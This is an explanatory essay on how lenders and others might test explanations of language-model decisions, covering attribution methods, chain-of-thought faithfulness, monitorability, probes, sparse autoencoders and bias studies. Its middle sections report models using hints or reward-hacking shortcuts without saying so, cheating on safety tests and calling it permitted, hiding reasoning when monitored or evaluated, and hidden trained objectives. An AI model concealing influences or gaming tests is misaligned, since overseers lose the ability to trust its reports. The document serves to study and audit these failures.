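Income alone lowers the applicant's chance of approval by 30 percentage points, but by 45 if she has also missed payments. The method splits the extra 15 points equally between the two facts. This convention is reasonable, but it makes the values awkward to use as advice. Clearing the missed payments would raise her chance of approval by 35 points, from 20% to 55%, rather than by the 27.5 points one might infer from the Shapley value.

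The values also depend on the reference applicant. If that person had the same low income as the applicant, income would score zero, because swapping it would change nothing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from international insurance guidance, in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history accounted for 40% of a premium. That percentage means little unless the insurer has chosen whom to compare the customer with.

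### LIME and counterfactuals

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. The software makes many altered copies of an application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of the facts in the application. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, so the formula describes how the model behaves on applications similar to that one.

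Someone has to decide which files count as near the applicant's. If the formula gives all eight files in the table equal weight, income scores 37.5 points, the missed payments 27.5 and the move 5, the same as their Shapley values. If it uses only the applicant's file and the three that differ from it by one fact, the scores become 45, 35 and 5, which add up to 85 although the gap between the applicants is 70.

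The order of importance is the same in both versions here, but it can differ. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research arguing that post hoc methods work badly in disputes, because a firm can pick whichever of several defensible explanations it likes. A lender can reduce this problem by fixing the method, the reference applicant and the range of changes before it sees any refusals.

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. If the bank approves anyone whose chance is above 50%, the table contains two changes that would reverse it. Raising the applicant's income to the reference level increases her chance to 65%, and clearing her missed payments increases it to 55%. Both explanations are true, but she would probably prefer the one she can act on.

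The bank can find the lowest income that would have been enough by halving the range at each step. Searching between £30,000 and £45,000 to the nearest £500 takes five steps, or 100 runs if the bank repeats each step 20 times. This method assumes that a higher income never reduces the chance of approval. A scorecard can guarantee that, but a language model might approve at £38,000 and refuse at £39,000.

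### Why free text is harder

The eight files in the example are easy to make because each fact is in a separate box. Language models mostly read prose, and removing a word from prose can reverse its meaning. If the software deletes "not" from "has not defaulted", a good record becomes a bad one. The scores then measure the model's reaction to damaged sentences rather than to what the applicant wrote.

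Repeated information also distorts the scores. An applicant's salary may appear on the form, on a payslip and in a bank statement. A method that deletes one passage at a time can give salary a very low score because the model still has the other two mentions. Shapley values would divide the credit among the three mentions, so each might rank below a minor fact that appears once.

Scoring whole facts works better for the bank. It can treat every mention of salary as one item and replace them all with another realistic figure. A person or another model must first find every mention, and a mistake leaves inconsistent figures in the file. The model may then refuse because of the inconsistency.

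The number of combinations to test doubles with each added fact, from 8 for three facts to 1,048,576 for 20. Treating each token of a 2,000-token file as a separate fact would require about 10⁶⁰² combinations, so in practice software samples random orders of the facts. With 20 facts, 500 orders take about 10,000 runs per applicant. A bank that refuses 20,000 people a year would need about 200 million runs.

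Random variation in the model's output increases the number of runs needed. If a vendor supplies only "approve" or "refuse", without the underlying probabilities, the bank has to estimate each probability by running the model repeatedly on the same input. With a true probability of 50%, an estimate from 20 runs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, more than twice the effect of the recent move in the example. Small Shapley values for a language model can therefore be pure noise, and a bank should report a margin of error with each one.

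### What a model writes about its own decision

A model can state reasons with its answer or write visible reasoning before it. It generates this text token by token, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text matches the calculation behind the decision.

Visible reasoning is a better candidate for an explanation, because the answer's tokens depend on the text before them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by planting sentences in the reasoning. One was an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. Sentences like this changed the outputs, but the models did not disclose them when asked afterwards, so asking was an unreliable way to learn what had affected the answer.

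The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar problem when it asked models whether they had broken the rules of a cybersecurity test. The models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Even when they acknowledged an act that AISI counted as cheating, they often said it was permitted.

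A bank may also never see the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers a summary of the reasoning and a count of its tokens, but not the text. Anthropic could return the text or a model-written summary, but some of its strongest models omitted both by default. A summary adds another step at which a reason can be lost, so a bank that stores summaries should label them as such in its logs.

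### Hints that models use without mentioning

Researchers often test visible reasoning by planting a hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was an answer key that the model had supposedly obtained without permission. When a hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

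Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so a loan officer can't treat a long, careful-looking explanation as a sign of honesty. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw let them earn full reward with wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw in over 99% of cases but, in most settings, mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

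Later tests on other models found much more disclosure, but often only in the model's reasoning, where most readers would miss it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer, but someone who read only the answer would have seen no acknowledgement in more than half of all cases. Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 94.7% of cases, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

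*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar gap, with hints acknowledged in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and 28.6% of answers. The figures come from keyword matching, which is crude because a text can mention a hint without stating that it mattered. The gap still matters to a lender because a refusal letter would normally draw on the answer. If the lender can obtain the reasoning, it should search that too before deciding which reasons to send.

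These studies disagree about which influences stay hidden. *Lie to Me* found that models were less open about social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. In Young's test, models acknowledged the professor's opinion in both texts more often than any other influence. A bank can't tell from these results whether its own model would disclose an influence such as a branch manager's remark that an applicant "seems unreliable", so it would have to test the model by adding such remarks to its inputs.

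A model can also easily use a multiple-choice hint without mentioning it, because copying an answer requires no written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that visible reasoning is worth monitoring even though monitoring misses some misbehaviour, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile.

### Why visible reasoning is becoming less informative

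Visible reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it, and this is becoming less often the case. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were declining. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were declining faster than they had expected.

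凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the research, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out a specified topic when the researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

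Lending differs from competition mathematics, but a typical loan file probably needs less than 40 minutes of thought, so a bank can't assume that a strong model needed its written reasoning to reach a recommendation. AISI limited its finding on omitted topics to models given explicit instructions, and gave no figure for how often models omit topics in ordinary use.

The trend seems to come partly from the way developers improve models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, November 2026) links better reasoning without writing to lower perplexity after pretraining and to some changes in model design. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

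Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could each increase a model's control over what it writes. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little such control and called this reassuring. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect, but they expect visible reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models.

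Models may also write differently when the input looks like a test. The Chinese article reports that in 96% of runs in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. A validator should therefore use files that look like real applications and not mention the test in the instructions.

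Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had been made less useful by earlier training. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models without this problem. Predicting an answer is easier than explaining it, though. Reasoning that said only "this applicant should be refused" would predict the refusal perfectly without giving its cause.

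### Penalties that reach the reasoning

Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to leave things out. A company may do this by accident, for example if the reasoning leaks into what the training program grades, which *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists among the current concerns about visible reasoning.

If a program that penalizes shortcuts also reads the model's reasoning, the model can raise its reward by still taking a shortcut but not mentioning it. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would then mistakenly think the model had improved.

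A lender could also do this deliberately. Suppose a bank trains its own model further and, wanting to avoid discrimination, lowers the reward whenever the model's reasoning mentions religion. Training could remove the mentions without removing religion's influence on decisions, and the bank would lose the text most likely to reveal that influence. It would be safer to leave the reasoning out of the reward and test whether religion changes the model's decisions.

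Keeping the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep it monitorable. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that a badly specified reward can also make reasoning harder to monitor. Another possible cause, according to the paper, is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the rewarded answer.

### A test of stated reasons

A bank can test whether a stated reason mattered by changing it. Suppose a model has recommended 500 refusals and named low income as the main reason each time. The figures that follow are invented, but the procedure would work for any reason the bank can edit.

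The bank first runs all 500 files again without changes. The model approves 15 of them (3%), which measures how often results vary by chance. The bank then raises the income in every file to that of a typical approved applicant, changes nothing else, and runs the files again. This time the model approves 390 (78%), so income mattered in most cases.

Next, the bank restores the incomes and deletes a sentence about the applicant's religion, which none of the refusals mentioned. The model approves 40 files (8%), 25 more than the 15 expected by chance, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 either way. Religion therefore seems to have affected some refusals that the model attributed to income.

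If deleting the length of residence had reversed 40 refusals, the notices might still be lawful without naming it, because a US lender has to give only the principal reasons. But the lender may not use religion at all. The bank should run the same comparison on approved files, where some approvals would turn into refusals if the model favoured one religion.

For the test to be valid, the bank must change the income everywhere in the file, or the contradiction may itself cause a refusal. It should choose the new income in advance, because a figure as high as £500,000 would reverse almost any refusal. It also has to choose which unnamed factors to test. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that choice in the study described earlier. A model proposed factors, software tested them on increasingly large samples, and the method flagged those that changed decisions without appearing in the reasoning.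 Across lending, hiring and university admissions, it found that the formality of an applicant's writing and their English proficiency affected decisions. A bank looking only for religion or race would have missed these effects.

### When two reasons are each enough

The simple test leaves 110 refusals in which raising the income did not change the decision. The model may still have given true reasons in some or all of these cases. Suppose these applicants had both a low income and missed payments, and the model named both. If either fact is enough for a refusal, raising the income alone would not change the decision.

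| Income | Payment record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's | Applicant's | Refuse |
| Raised | Applicant's | Refuse |
| Applicant's | Cleared | Refuse |
| Raised | Cleared | Approve |

Changing either fact alone has no effect, so the simple test would reject both reasons, even though each is enough for a refusal. Shapley values avoid this problem. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, income scores −1 when the bank adds it first and 0 when the bank adds it second, for an average of −½. The payment record scores the same.

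The bank repairs the test by changing all the named reasons together and then restoring them one at a time. Suppose it raises the income and clears the payment record in the 110 files, and the model approves 80. The bank then restores the low income in those 80 and keeps the payment record clear. The model refuses 68 again, so low income alone was enough for a refusal in those cases. It still approves the other 12, so income made no difference to those applicants in any combination, and the bank had been about to send them a false reason.

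The model still refuses 30 applicants after both changes, so some unnamed factor must be enough for it to refuse them. Income might have been enough too. The bank can check whether income alone is enough by inserting only the applicant's income into an approved customer's file. It should also look for the unnamed factor.

The test confirms income as a reason for 458 of the 500 applicants (91.6%), rejects it for 12 (2.4%) and leaves 30 unsettled. Those 12 alone exceed the illustrative 1% limit suggested earlier for reasons with no effect. Without the repair, the failure rate would have appeared to be 22%, and the bank might have scrapped a system that needed a narrower fix.

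Even the repaired test cannot show which facts the model used when each was sufficient for refusal. The model might in principle have refused because of the missed payments alone. Its answers to every altered file would be the same whether or not it also gave weight to the income, so only evidence from its activations could distinguish the two cases.

### Comparisons in medicine

The most systematic clinical study, *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025), uses a similar design. A language model picked out the concepts in a medical exam question, such as a symptom or the patient's age, and wrote versions that changed one concept at a time. Matton and colleagues estimated how much each concept affected the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared this with how often the models' explanations cited it. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced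 the answer.

The method scores an explanation by how well the concepts it cites match those that influenced the model's answer, so it can detect both omitted and invented causes. It was tested on exam questions, which are tidier than hospital records, and on three models that are now old. A hospital could apply the same design to its own notes, but a clinician would have to check that each altered case was still medically possible. For example, removing a fever from a note that also describes treatment for it would make the note contradictory.

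### Citations as explanations

A citation can support an answer without having caused it. A doctor or lawyer mostly needs the support, because they can read the source and judge the answer for themselves. But cited sources often don't support the answer. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the cited sources did not support about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search. Nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

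A cited source can support an answer without having influenced it, because a model can produce the answer from its training and then attach a passage that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat and colleagues, 2024) found that up to 57% of citations in its tests were unfaithful in this sense.

Removing the cited passage and running the model again gives some evidence of whether the model used it. If the answer changes, the passage probably mattered. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the passage or found the same fact elsewhere in the file, which is again the problem of two sufficient reasons. To tell these cases apart, the bank or hospital would have to remove every passage that contains the fact.

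Citations are less useful to a refused borrower. A link to page 3 of a bank statement shows where the model found an income of £30,000 and would help the applicant spot a misreading, but it doesn't establish that income was a principal reason for the refusal.

### Which explanations could meet the US credit rule

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons that accurately describe the factors they considered. No explanation method automatically meets this requirement, but some come closer than others.

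| Explanation | Could it supply the reasons? | What the lender would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for whole facts | Probably | That the values are stable and the reference applicant is sensible |
| LIME scores for whole facts | Possibly | The same, and that the ranking survives a change in how near the copies must be |
| A counterfactual | Not by itself | That the fact it names was a principal reason, and that it leaves out no other |
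| The model's stated reasons | Only after testing | That changing each reason affects the decision |
| Visible reasoning | Only as a source of candidates | The same as for stated reasons |
| Citations | No | Nothing would be enough, because a source is not a reason |

The most practical procedure may combine them. The model chooses up to three reasons from a list, the bank runs the repaired test on them, and the notice includes only those that pass. Three reasons have eight combinations, so testing each combination 20 times takes 160 runs per refusal. At one cent a run, that costs $1.60, which a lender can afford on most loans. If no reason passes, an officer should decide the application from scratch.

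This procedure tests only the reasons the model proposes, so the list could still omit a principal reason. To find such omissions, the bank needs the separate check on unnamed factors, which it can run on a sample each month.

### Michael Hsu's case for actionability

In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, Michael Hsu, acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency from May 2021 to February 2025, compares a conventional risk model to a mechanical watch. When it fails, a risk manager can take it apart, find the broken piece and replace it. Nobody can yet do this with a language model, so he wants banks and supervisors to focus on whether a bank can see enough to diagnose a failure and fix it, rather than on explaining the model's workings. *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability*, an article in Risk.net, describes his approach as more "decision-focused".

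Hsu recommends visible reasoning, logs that trace an agent's steps, and what he calls a chain of prompts. In his example, a bank investigating possible money laundering gives the model ten prompts in order, rather than just asking it whether a transaction is suspicious. The prompts have the model summarise the transaction, mark each item on a list of warning signs true or false, check sanctions lists, give a risk score with its five main drivers, and propose innocent as well as criminal explanations. The last prompt has it choose whether to report the transaction, drop it or escalate it. The bank's compliance staff write the prompts, and a reviewer who finds a mistake can trace it to one step and rewrite that step.

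Hsu concedes that visible reasoning can be unfaithful, that hostile instructions in the data can hijack a chain of prompts, and that long chains become brittle. He still considers these tools more practical than waiting for a breakthrough in interpretability. He was arguing against applying SR 11-7 too literally to language models. Supervisors have since replaced that letter with guidance that excludes such models, which leaves banks freer to try his approach.

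The main objection is that a plausible explanation may be false and lead to the wrong repair. Suppose the model reports a customer because of their nationality but gives a pattern of cash deposits as the reason. The bank rewrites the prompt about deposits, and the wrongful reports continue. Hsu could reply that the bank would notice the repair had failed and look further. That is a fair answer for errors that recur and that someone later detects, but it does little for a borrower who is refused once and given the wrong reasons.

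His example is also less demanding than lending. US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so it does not have to explain the report to them. In lending, Regulation B legally requires an explanation.

The chain of prompts is strongest where staff can check a step against a record, such as a sanctions list, and weakest where it asks for five drivers "with weight percentages". The model would write these percentages without calculating how much each driver affected the decision, though they would look much like Shapley values. The bank could compute real scores by switching each warning sign from true to false and rerunning the later steps. This would take little compute because there are few signs and each has only two values.

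The bank should also control what the last step can read. If all ten prompts belong to one conversation, the recommendation can depend on anything in the original file, including details that no earlier step reported. If the last prompt receives only the list of warning signs and a summary that staff have checked, the customer's nationality can't affect the recommendation directly, but it may already have affected how the model filled in the list.

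## Explanations from inside the model

When low income and missed payments are each enough for a refusal, changing the facts in the file can't establish which one the model used. Someone who has the weights can also study the activations between the file and the answer. A probe tests what information the activations contain, ablation tests the effect of removing part of it, and circuit tracing tries to follow the calculation from input to output.

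### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A bank could use one to check whether its lending model infers applicants' religion from files that never state it.

1. The bank writes 2,000 synthetic applications. Half contain a hint of one religion, such as donations to a temple, and the others contain donations to a secular charity.
2. It runs the model on each application and records the activations x at one layer, averaged over the tokens.
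3. It fits a list of weights w and an offset b so that 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))) is close to 1 for applications with the hint and close to 0 for the others. The language model itself stays unchanged.
4. It tests the probe on applications that it kept out of step 3.

Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random application with the property higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

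A high AUC is evidence that the information is present, but the model may never use it. To test whether it does, the bank can push the activations along w and count how many decisions change. Those changes are evidence of causation only if equally large pushes in random directions change far fewer decisions.

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) trained probes on three small open-weight models to detect 26 facts that matter in US trade-secret cases, such as whether the owner took security measures. The text consisted of short passages written by a language model. Every probe reached an AUC of at least 0.998 at its best layer, but a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did almost as well, so the probes may have detected wording rather than legal concepts. Zhang and Ashley left interventions on the models to future work, so a law firm can't conclude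 from their results that a model relies on security measures when it predicts who will win.

### Switching off a feature

Ablation means removing part of a model's activations while it runs. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher looks for features that are more active on files with some property, sets one to zero, rebuilds the activations and lets the model finish. If the answer changes, the feature may have helped cause the original answer.

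Part of the change may come from the SAE's own error in rebuilding the activations. In the toy customer-service system, the activations were 1.0 and 0.5, and the option "look up the order" scored 2.5. Suppose an SAE rebuilds them as 0.8 and 0.6, with one feature for each number. Switching off the feature for 0.6 leaves 0.8 and 0, and the score falls by 0.9, to 1.6. But using the SAE's version lowers the score by 0.3 even with both features on. Adding the SAE's error back gives 1.0 and −0.1, for a score of 1.9, so the feature itself accounts for 0.6 of the fall.

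*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes this correction and further checks, such as edits of the same size elsewhere and tests for side effects. Even a well-controlled edit proves only what the edit does. The survey describes a case in which an edit changed the answer through a route that the model didn't use before the edit. An edit can also wrongly suggest that the model didn't use a feature, because switching the feature off may change nothing if the model has a backup route. This is the problem of two sufficient reasons again.

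### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. The simplest way to look for one is patching. A researcher runs the model on two versions of a sentence, copies one component's activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Barclays analysts Tatsat and Shater (2025) patched GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, on short financial sentences. Components in layers 8 and 10 most influenced whether the model gave the right word. In their main example, they replaced "increase" with "decrease" in "its stock price will likely increase". Changing the earlier statement that revenue "grows" would have better tested whether the model used the information about revenue.

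Patching identifies important components but not how they connect. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a fuller method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*:

1. They train networks similar to SAEs, called transcoders, to imitate parts of the model using features that people can label.
2. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, which gives a graph.
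3. They remove the weak connections and group related features.
4. They suppress or replace a group in the original model and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". It answered "Sacramento" when researchers replaced those features with ones for California. This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step.

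A trace like this could in principle show which of two sufficient reasons a model acted on when it refused a loan. If the features for missed payments fed into the refusal and the features for low income had no effect beyond the middle layers, low income was not a reason for that refusal. But the Anthropic team got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took them hours, and a loan file can run to thousands of words.

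### Race in mortgage decisions

Tatsat and Shater also tried to detect bias in loan files. They found SAE features that activated on sentences they had written to sound biased, then flagged text in which those features made up a large share of the active features. In their five examples, the share was 36% to 41% for the three flagged sentences and 25% to 28% for the other two. The flagged sentences all mention gender explicitly, as in "single mother", so a word search would also have caught them. The method detects biased wording, but a validator mainly needs to know whether the model's decisions are biased.

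In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications. Each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans, and the model could answer only "approve" or "deny". Approval rates did not differ by race, but the average difference between the two groups' activations inside the model grew from layer to layer almost until the end. Tripathy and Buckmann work at the Bank of England but present the draft as their own views.

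They then added this difference to the activations of individual applications. At sensitive layers this reversed nearly all decisions, but mostly in one direction. Pushing approved white applicants towards the Black average could lead to refusals, while the opposite push had much less effect. In a Qwen model the opposite push had the larger effect, so a bank can't assume that one model's hidden bias resembles another's.

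The weakest push was five times the average difference between the groups and the strongest was forty times, so the experiment shows what the model could do with racial information rather than what it does with an ordinary application. A bank whose model treats matched applicants equally still has good evidence that the model is fair on those files. The hidden difference matters more when the model changes. Tripathy and Buckmann made the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer, so banks have a strong reason to repeat the matched-pair test after every update.

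Attempts to attribute the difference between the groups to particular SAE features failed. A validator who searched only for a feature labelled "race" might therefore have missed the difference.

### Editing activations in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real CVs altered to suggest different races or genders. With simple instructions that warned against bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then kept the warning but added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

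Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signals changed, and its visible reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks first computed a direction u for each trait at every layer, from the average difference between two groups in a separate synthetic dataset. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

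v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Suppose the activations for male candidates average 4 along the gender direction and those for female candidates average 2, so the midpoint is 3. An activation at 4.5 moves down by 1.5, and one at 1.8 moves up by 1.2. Every candidate ends up at 3, so the next layer receives the same value along that direction for all of them.

The edit cut the gaps to under 2.5 points, and usually under 1, in four open-weight models. In Mistral Small 24B, for example, the realistic details had raised the race gap from 2 to 11 points. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, although the researchers had derived the directions from other signals. On the general-knowledge exam MMLU, three of the models lost 0.1 to 1.1 points, and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7.

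This is the strongest practical result among the sector studies because it fixed a problem that written warnings had not. It covers only two races and two genders, so a bank that edits its model for these could still disadvantage older or disabled applicants.

### Racial associations in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, trained a probe on SAE features from two small Gemma models to predict whether patients were Black or white. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes mentioned race. The feature that predicted race best was active on "African American", as expected, but also on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

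Turning this feature up increased the share of patients the models judged to be at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Features for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points. The models had to name the patient's race at the start of each answer, but the reasons they gave never mentioned it.

Ahsan and Wallace then tried switching the feature off. They asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black.

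| Condition | Before | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation hardly helped on more realistic tasks. The models decided, for example, whether a patient's notes pointed to a condition or whether a patient should get pain relief, and only the stated race varied. Switching off seven or nine race features changed the balance between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. A written instruction to ignore race reduced the gap in four of five tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

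The contrast with hiring may come from the method, since Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and used plain averages instead of SAE features. It may also come from the subject, since race is statistically linked to some diseases and a model's information about race may be mixed with medical information it needs. The two studies differ in too many ways to determine the cause.

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* reports more favourable results for SAEs. The researchers sorted 8,617 discharge summaries into 17 broad disease groups, using codes assigned by trained hospital staff, and looked for matching features in 11 open models. The best single features came fairly close to full probes, with AUCs of up to 0.92 against 0.93. Directions built from SAE features also influenced the models' answers more than plain averages did, but steering along these directions produced only 1.1 to 2.3 more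 correct diagnoses per hundred cases in the Qwen models.

### Could a fixed SAE help to review an update?

A validator who receives a new version of a model would like to know what changed inside it. Comparing separately trained SAEs doesn't show this directly, because feature 500 in one has no connection with feature 500 in another. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on activations from a small Qwen model and from 12 later versions saved during reinforcement learning in mathematics. They then froze the SAE and measured how much each feature's average activity changed between the first version and the last.

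About ten features, mainly in the late layers, accounted for most of the change. The features that became more active mostly concerned presentation, such as paragraph breaks and mathematical symbols. Consistent with this, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

To test for causation, Du and colleagues added the amplified features to the original model, which then scored 19.2% on the strict measure, slightly above the trained model. Adding random directions did not have the same effect. Longer training did improve the mathematics itself somewhat.

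A bank could use the same method to decide what to test. It would run both versions of the model on its own loan files and list the features whose activity had changed most. If a feature for informal writing had become more active, the validator could rewrite some applications more formally and test whether the decisions changed.

The method could not justify approving the update. The SAE did not capture about 52% of the variation in the activations, so a change that affected lending might not appear in its features. Ablation gave clear results in the model with 1.5 billion parameters but was inconclusive at 3 and 7 billion. The method also needs model versions with comparable activations, so it would not work if a vendor supplied an entirely new model.

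Ordinary tests, such as counting the words in a model's answers, can also be enough to reveal a change in its behavior. In one long training run, the average answer to the training questions shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to give a bare answer.

### How far to trust SAE features

In March 2025, Google DeepMind, which had published some of the most widely used SAEs, reported that simple probes on raw activations detected harmful requests better than probes on SAE features. The tests included kinds of harmful requests that were missing from the training data. The team gave SAE research a lower priority after these results. A bank that already knows what it is looking for may get better results from a plain probe, which is also cheaper.

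Feature labels are another weakness. One feature that Ahsan and Wallace examined had the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it was active on mentions of heart valve replacements. They had to relabel the features using clinical text. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples where the feature is active, and they want tests on similar cases where the feature should stay inactive. They also cite experiments in which features from models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained models on some measures of interpretability.

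A feature may also merge concepts that the law treats separately. In one of Zhang and Ashley's models, the same feature best predicted both whether someone could reverse-engineer a product and whether the defendant had done so. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) adds that researchers have mostly demonstrated SAE features on easily spotted patterns in text. It remains unclear whether the features also capture deeper behaviour.

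Results vary with the SAE as well. Du and colleagues trained five types on the same activations and compared the features that reinforcement learning had amplified most. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, features from different sparse types matched at about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. The match between the sparse types and two much denser ones was close to random. The general finding about formatting held for all five, so a validator can put more trust in a pattern that several SAEs share than in any single feature.

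Closed weights are the most basic limit on explanations from inside the model, as they are on steering. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in three commercial models but could edit only open-weight models.

### Tests before release and models built to be readable

Defenders of SAEs reply that a probe finds only what someone has thought to look for. Ahsan and Wallace had no reason to train a probe for "incarceration", but the SAE led them to it. This is a good argument for using SAEs to explore a model, provided that researchers then test the findings by other means.

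Some developers already examine a model's internal activity before release. Before launching Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for activations linked to the model recognising that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed some of these activations, the model misbehaved more often, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look somewhat safer than it was. A bank cannot discover this from the model's answers alone, so it should ask vendors whether they run such tests and what they found.

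In an earlier Anthropic experiment, four teams searched for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, and the team that could only exchange text with the model did not. The training data may have helped as much as the weights did.

Another response is to build models that are easier to interpret. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first scores named concepts, such as "irregular income", and a weighted sum of those scores gives the decision. The last step is as clear as a scorecard, but somebody still has to explain why the network gave the income a high score for irregularity. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported training small language models with most weights fixed at zero. People could follow the resulting circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark, but the models needed far more computing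 power than ordinary ones of similar ability.

A more practical option for lenders is to use a language model to design the decision rule but not to apply it. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) describes a program that has a language model propose questions about applicants and keeps improving the ones that predict default. The program produces a list of thresholds, such as using more than 40% of available revolving credit, that a credit officer can check against a credit report. A language model asked to judge the same applicants directly did no better than chance and rated 81% of them as risky when only half were. The researchers caution that they have not established whether these thresholds would be legally valid reasons in an adverse action notice.

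### Who could use these explanations

Interpretability methods are most useful to a validator with an open-weight model. The validator can use probes and SAE features to find influences worth testing, and can sometimes remove one with an edit like Karvonen and Marks's. The evidence for approving the model should still come from its decisions on the bank's own files, although the Federal Reserve accepts interpretability measures for some other kinds of model.

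A list of active features doesn't adequately explain to an applicant why they were refused credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that, for credit scoring systems, the official commentary on Regulation B forbids leaving out any principal reason for a refusal. A bank can't rule out such an omission with an SAE that misses half the variation in the activations. It could use features to find candidate reasons, but it would have to confirm them by changing the application and checking whether the decision changes, and then write them in plain words.

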